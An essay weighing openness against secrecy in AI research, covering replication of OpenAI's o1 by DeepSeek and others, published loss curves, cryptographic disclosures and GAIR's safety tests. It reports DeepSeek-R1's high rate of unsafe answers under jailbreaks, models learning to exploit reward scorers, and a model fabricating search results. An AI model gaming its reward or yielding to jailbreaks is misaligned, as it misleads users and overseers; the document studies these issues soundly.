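Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run, and he favored letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. On that view, a laboratory could keep its methods for improving reasoning private but should publish what it learns about controlling the resulting model, including any safety methods that failed. Publishing this would do little to speed up a competitor and may help it avoid relying on a bad safeguard.

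### What the laboratories chose to publish in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of its models' prediction error. He admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh this concern. He wanted laboratories to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and to pass each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

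Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, soon used the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to examine the record for 13 models. They found that the logarithm of perplexity, a form of the same measure, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. In return, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published his company's curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarking that laboratories "rarely share this kind of data".

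Both companies published results without the methods behind them. A rival can learn from the curve how far ahead OpenAI is, but not how it got there. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI taught o1 to reason. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. He inferred that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. He also passed on a concern that the curve's shape might be an artifact of the measurement, though he doubted that it was. If his inference is right, OpenAI was most open about a stage of training that contributed little to its progress in those years.

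Two announcements about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, show a more careful use of secrecy. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing a complete attack also lets anyone run the code and check that it recovers keys, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains.

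On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so the public could not check these attacks as it could the earlier one on HAWK. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

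Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports the decision. The newer "post-quantum" standards already offer a defense because they don't share the weaknesses, but organizations need time to adopt them. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A warning gives defenders most of what they need, since they can switch without knowing how the attacks work, while the method would mainly help attackers. The secrecy may not last, because if two laboratories found weaknesses separately, a third could too. But it only has to last until enough organizations have switched. When OpenAI decided to hide o1's reasoning in 2024, it set no such end point.

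## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

### Does secrecy slow replication?

GAIR and OpenAI both assume that secrecy slows other researchers. GAIR complained that secrecy about o1 was holding back technical progress. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning partly for competitive advantage, which makes sense only if hiding it delays rivals. They disagree about whether the delay does harm, which depends on how long it lasts.

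OpenAI's lead with o1 was short. By November 22, 2024, 71 days after OpenAI announced the model, GAIR could already score early reasoning models from Moonshot AI, Kunlun and DeepSeek on its transparency index. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the announcement, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and an account of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model solved 79.8 percent of problems on the 2024 AIME contest, against 79.2 percent for the version of o1 available then. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of o1's output and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1's, according to a newsletter post published the next day, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). The post argues that a new training recipe seldom protects a company for long, because a proof of concept or a leak usually spreads the knowledge.

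DeepSeek's method did not depend on o1's hidden text. Guo and colleagues also tried it on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was released. The trained model solved 22.3 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The evidence for R1 itself is less clear, because DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them deliberately.

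Hiding the reasoning text probably protected OpenAI more than hiding the method did. Guo and colleagues applied their reinforcement learning method directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps and reached 47.0 percent on AIME. A Qwen model of the same size that they fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1 reached 72.6 percent.

Other groups soon managed with far fewer samples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions and paired them with reasoning text from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a model that displayed its reasoning. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them in 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, or about seven processor-hours. Its AIME score rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15, and to 17 with a technique that made it reason for longer. That beat o1-preview, although o1-preview stayed well ahead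 on graduate-level science questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the team replaced Gemini's text with R1's for a later version. OpenAI's secrecy about its own reasoning text protected much less once Google and DeepSeek showed theirs.

The overall lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has stayed about the same. The research group Epoch AI once put it at three months on its index of model capability, and now puts the average since January 2026 at four. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In the latest estimate, from December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match earlier frontier scores. It finds Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

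After two years of secrecy, the laboratories are therefore still ahead, but not far ahead. These estimates compare only released models, however, and the laboratories have stronger ones in-house. The gap also reflects differences in computing power and data. To isolate the effect of secrecy, someone would have to measure how long equally equipped rivals took to match methods of similar difficulty, some published at once and others kept secret. If the times were about equal, secrecy would have gained OpenAI little, and GAIR would have less reason to object to it.

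### Do published guesses and failures save others work?

GAIR's boldest published guess was that, of the parts of o1's technology it had decoded, journey learning was the most crucial. DeepSeek got similar behavior from its R1-Zero model without showing it any worked solutions.

In DeepSeek's method, the model writes 16 answers to each question. A program checks whether the final answer is right and the format correct, but ignores the reasoning in between. It then compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

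*Advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the correct answers and less likely to write text like the wrong ones.

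Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. At one point it suddenly started using "wait" much more often. GAIR had counted that word, among others, in o1's examples.

GAIR correctly identified backtracking as the behavior to aim for. Guo and colleagues share its objection to ordinary worked solutions, which they say often leave out reflection and checking. But their large model learned to backtrack without the trees and constructed mistakes that GAIR used to teach this behavior. This shows that journey learning is unnecessary for a model of that size, but it can't show whether OpenAI used something similar, since a different company may have reached the same result in a different way.

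Training on long thoughts still proved useful. DeepSeek first trained the full R1 on thousands of them, mainly to make its reasoning readable. The s1 team did well with 1,000, even though its automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the solutions correct. Training on the team's whole pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the 1,000, which supports GAIR's decision to use a small dataset in LIMO.

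DeepSeek published two failures that bear directly on GAIR's approach. The first involved process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a single step and harder to judge whether it was right, and they say a model in training inevitably learns to exploit the scorer. The second involved Monte Carlo tree search, a technique behind the Go program AlphaGo that explores many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Text offers far more continuations than a board game, so the team capped the number at each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions.

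Neither failure refutes GAIR's method, because GAIR used its tree and scorer to build training examples, and Guo and colleagues agree that such scorers can help guide a search. But news of these failures could have been useful earlier. In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1, still said that OpenAI had probably used tree search in training. DeepSeek disclosed its failures only once it had a success to announce. If it knew of them by the autumn, a running report of the kind GAIR proposes might have saved other groups some months.

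Readers can also conclude too much from a reported failure. DeepSeek gave reasons for its two failures but no scores, and cautioned that the approaches might still work. A day after the release, Interconnects was already planning a post on their "demise". The same paper contains a clearer example. In early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on AIME, and Guo and colleagues advise others to use large models. Yet they also improved an Alibaba model of the same size that o1 had not influenced. Both results can be true because the two experiments started from different base models, but a group that read only the first result might have abandoned small models too soon, which is the more serious kind of error in the earlier trial-and-error calculation.

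Other researchers have made little documented use of GAIR's own reports. Muennighoff and colleagues mention the first one in passing, as an example of a "multi-agent" approach, a side method that GAIR had covered in a paragraph. They made more use of OlympicArena, an earlier GAIR collection of contest problems, which supplied 4,250 of their candidate questions. In a guide to replicating o1, Hu (2024) cites Part 2 as a case where distillation achieved excellent results, although GAIR had published it partly as a warning against relying on distillation. These researchers used GAIR's data and successful results, but none of them mentions that its reports helped them avoid an approach that would have failed.

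Reading papers takes time too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counts 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 2,000 hours to skim them, a full working year. In October 2026 arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. GAIR's reports came six to eight weeks apart and would have stayed within that limit, but weekly updates would exceed it unless team members took turns submitting them or posted them elsewhere.

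Citations are a poor measure of how much published failures save other researchers, because someone who drops an idea after reading about a failure rarely writes a paper about it. A survey of the groups that tried to replicate o1 would be more informative. Interviewers could ask which experiments the groups canceled and what they had read beforehand, then check whether any of the canceled ideas later worked for someone else.

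### Does spreading reasoning methods raise risk?

The laboratories worry that publishing methods and weights will give capable models to people who remove the safeguards. GAIR expects openness to make development more responsible. Its own safety test checked only whether training on long reasoning makes a model less safe.

For Part 2, Zhen Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose Qwen model, separate from their mathematics model, on 10,750 examples of o1-style reasoning in English and Chinese. They asked it 600 safety questions before and after fine-tuning and used GAIR's own Safety-J model to judge the answers. The share of safe answers fell from 94.3 to 93.0 percent, a difference of eight answers that chance could easily produce. On WildSafety, one of the three question sets, it fell from 92 to 86.5 percent, or 11 answers out of 200, which is harder to attribute to chance.

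On another set of questions, Flames, the model gave three more safe answers after fine-tuning than before. One question was about storing and charging an electric bicycle in a building's corridor. The original model recommended locks, while the fine-tuned one began with the danger of fire. GAIR concluded that longer reasoning can help a model notice hazards but can't replace safety training, which its mathematical examples did not provide.

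DeepSeek's tests found a much larger effect. R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot model, share the same base, so the difference between them comes from later training. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to risky questions, asked plainly and then with a "jailbreak", wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. The filter is a separate system that DeepSeek recommends running alongside the model.

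| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

With the filter, R1 was about as safe as V3 under attack, largely because the combined system refused 87.3 percent of the jailbreak questions. But people who download the weights can run R1 without the filter. DeepSeek warns that stronger reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable.

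Open-weight models lag closed models by somewhat more in computer security than in general. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. When a closed model reaches a new level of hacking skill, defenders therefore have roughly half a year before anyone can download a comparable model.

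All this evidence is about models whose weights people can download. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) also focuses mainly on weights. It reviews research on fully open models and finds that openness can favor attackers. Access to the weights helps attackers most, but knowing the data and the training process can help too. Defenders can study the same material, but they have no cheap and reliable way to fix a weakness once they find it, and may have to retrain the model.

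Zingg and colleagues suggest judging weights, data and training process separately, and don't recommend one level of openness for every case. That approach would allow much of what GAIR wants to publish. For example, a note explaining why one data mixture failed helps an attacker far less than a finished model does.

None of these studies measured how much publishing a reasoning method adds to the harm people can do. Researchers could start by giving volunteers either DeepSeek's V3 or its R1, both without the filter, and comparing the two groups' progress on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. If R1 helped no more than V3, the case for keeping reasoning methods secret would be much weaker. If R1 helped much more, the laboratories would still have to show that secrecy delays such models long enough for defenders to prepare.

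### Does openness let outsiders catch errors?

The summary on the code page for GAIR's Part 2 contains an error that any reader can find by comparing it with the paper. According to the summary, the fine-tuned models showed "reduced hallucination, and improved safety". The paper's results show lower average safety, as described above, and no general gain in factual accuracy.

| Test of factual accuracy | Before | After |
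|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10.58% | 10.41% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 47.08% | 45.76% |
| ChineseFactEval, general questions | 69.08% | 62.65% |
| ChineseFactEval, misleading questions | 89.70% | 92.65% |

The only improvement was in the last row, which measures how well a model resists a false suggestion in the question. According to the paper's abstract, the model is "significantly" less likely to give in, but according to the main text it is "slightly" less likely. Zhen Huang and colleagues attribute the losses largely to longer reasoning, in which the model sometimes pretended to use a search engine and made up the results.

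Readers can see the mismatch because GAIR published the unfavorable numbers, which counts in favor of openness. But publishing them didn't get the error fixed. The summary was still on the code page in May 2026, about eighteen months after the paper came out.

DeepSeek submitted its work on R1 to the journal *Nature*, which published it in September 2025 after peer review. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand", allowing others to verify and improve its algorithms.

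A researcher in AI governance was less satisfied and published a critique, and *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* explains how it came about. The researcher objects that the main text says only that the training data came from the internet, and that the supplement gives the number of problems but not their sources or how DeepSeek collected them. The researcher also calls the safety tests thorough but static. These are gaps in disclosure, and the account does not identify a wrong result. That may mean the results are sound, or that outsiders lacked the material to challenge them.

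Training data remains the weak point of open releases. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Guo and colleagues say that they release the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "at xxx", a placeholder for the address. They had given the data to the journal's reviewers as an attachment. Mozilla also found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

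More complete sharing seems to help people check results. Gundersen and colleagues, whose figures Coakley and colleagues use, reproduced six of seven AI papers that shared code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone. With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance, and careful researchers may be more willing to share their code.

Even when a developer shares everything about a large model, users can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data, and have to trust the developer. Zingg and colleagues point out that training the same model twice on the same data usually gives different weights, and that few outsiders could afford to try. Outsiders can still do useful checks, such as searching the training data for test questions, which Marin found in its own data.

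The argument for openness is strongest in safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers have to show that it won't do something harmful. No set of tests covers every situation, so a claim of safety deserves belief only after others have tried hard to disprove it. Navaie therefore calls for "radical up-front openness" and "full transparency of methods". The detailed proposal is more moderate, with four levels of disclosure that take dangerous information and commercial secrets into account.

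Navaie also examined ten published papers on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. The sample is small and only one person classified the papers, but the result suggests that published work often goes unchecked. Outsiders need time, money and some reward for checking, as well as access.

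Researchers could test GAIR's position directly by planting known errors in a set of otherwise similar releases. Some releases would include only a paper, and others would also include the data, code and training logs. The researchers would count how many errors outside reviewers found in each release and how many the developers then corrected.
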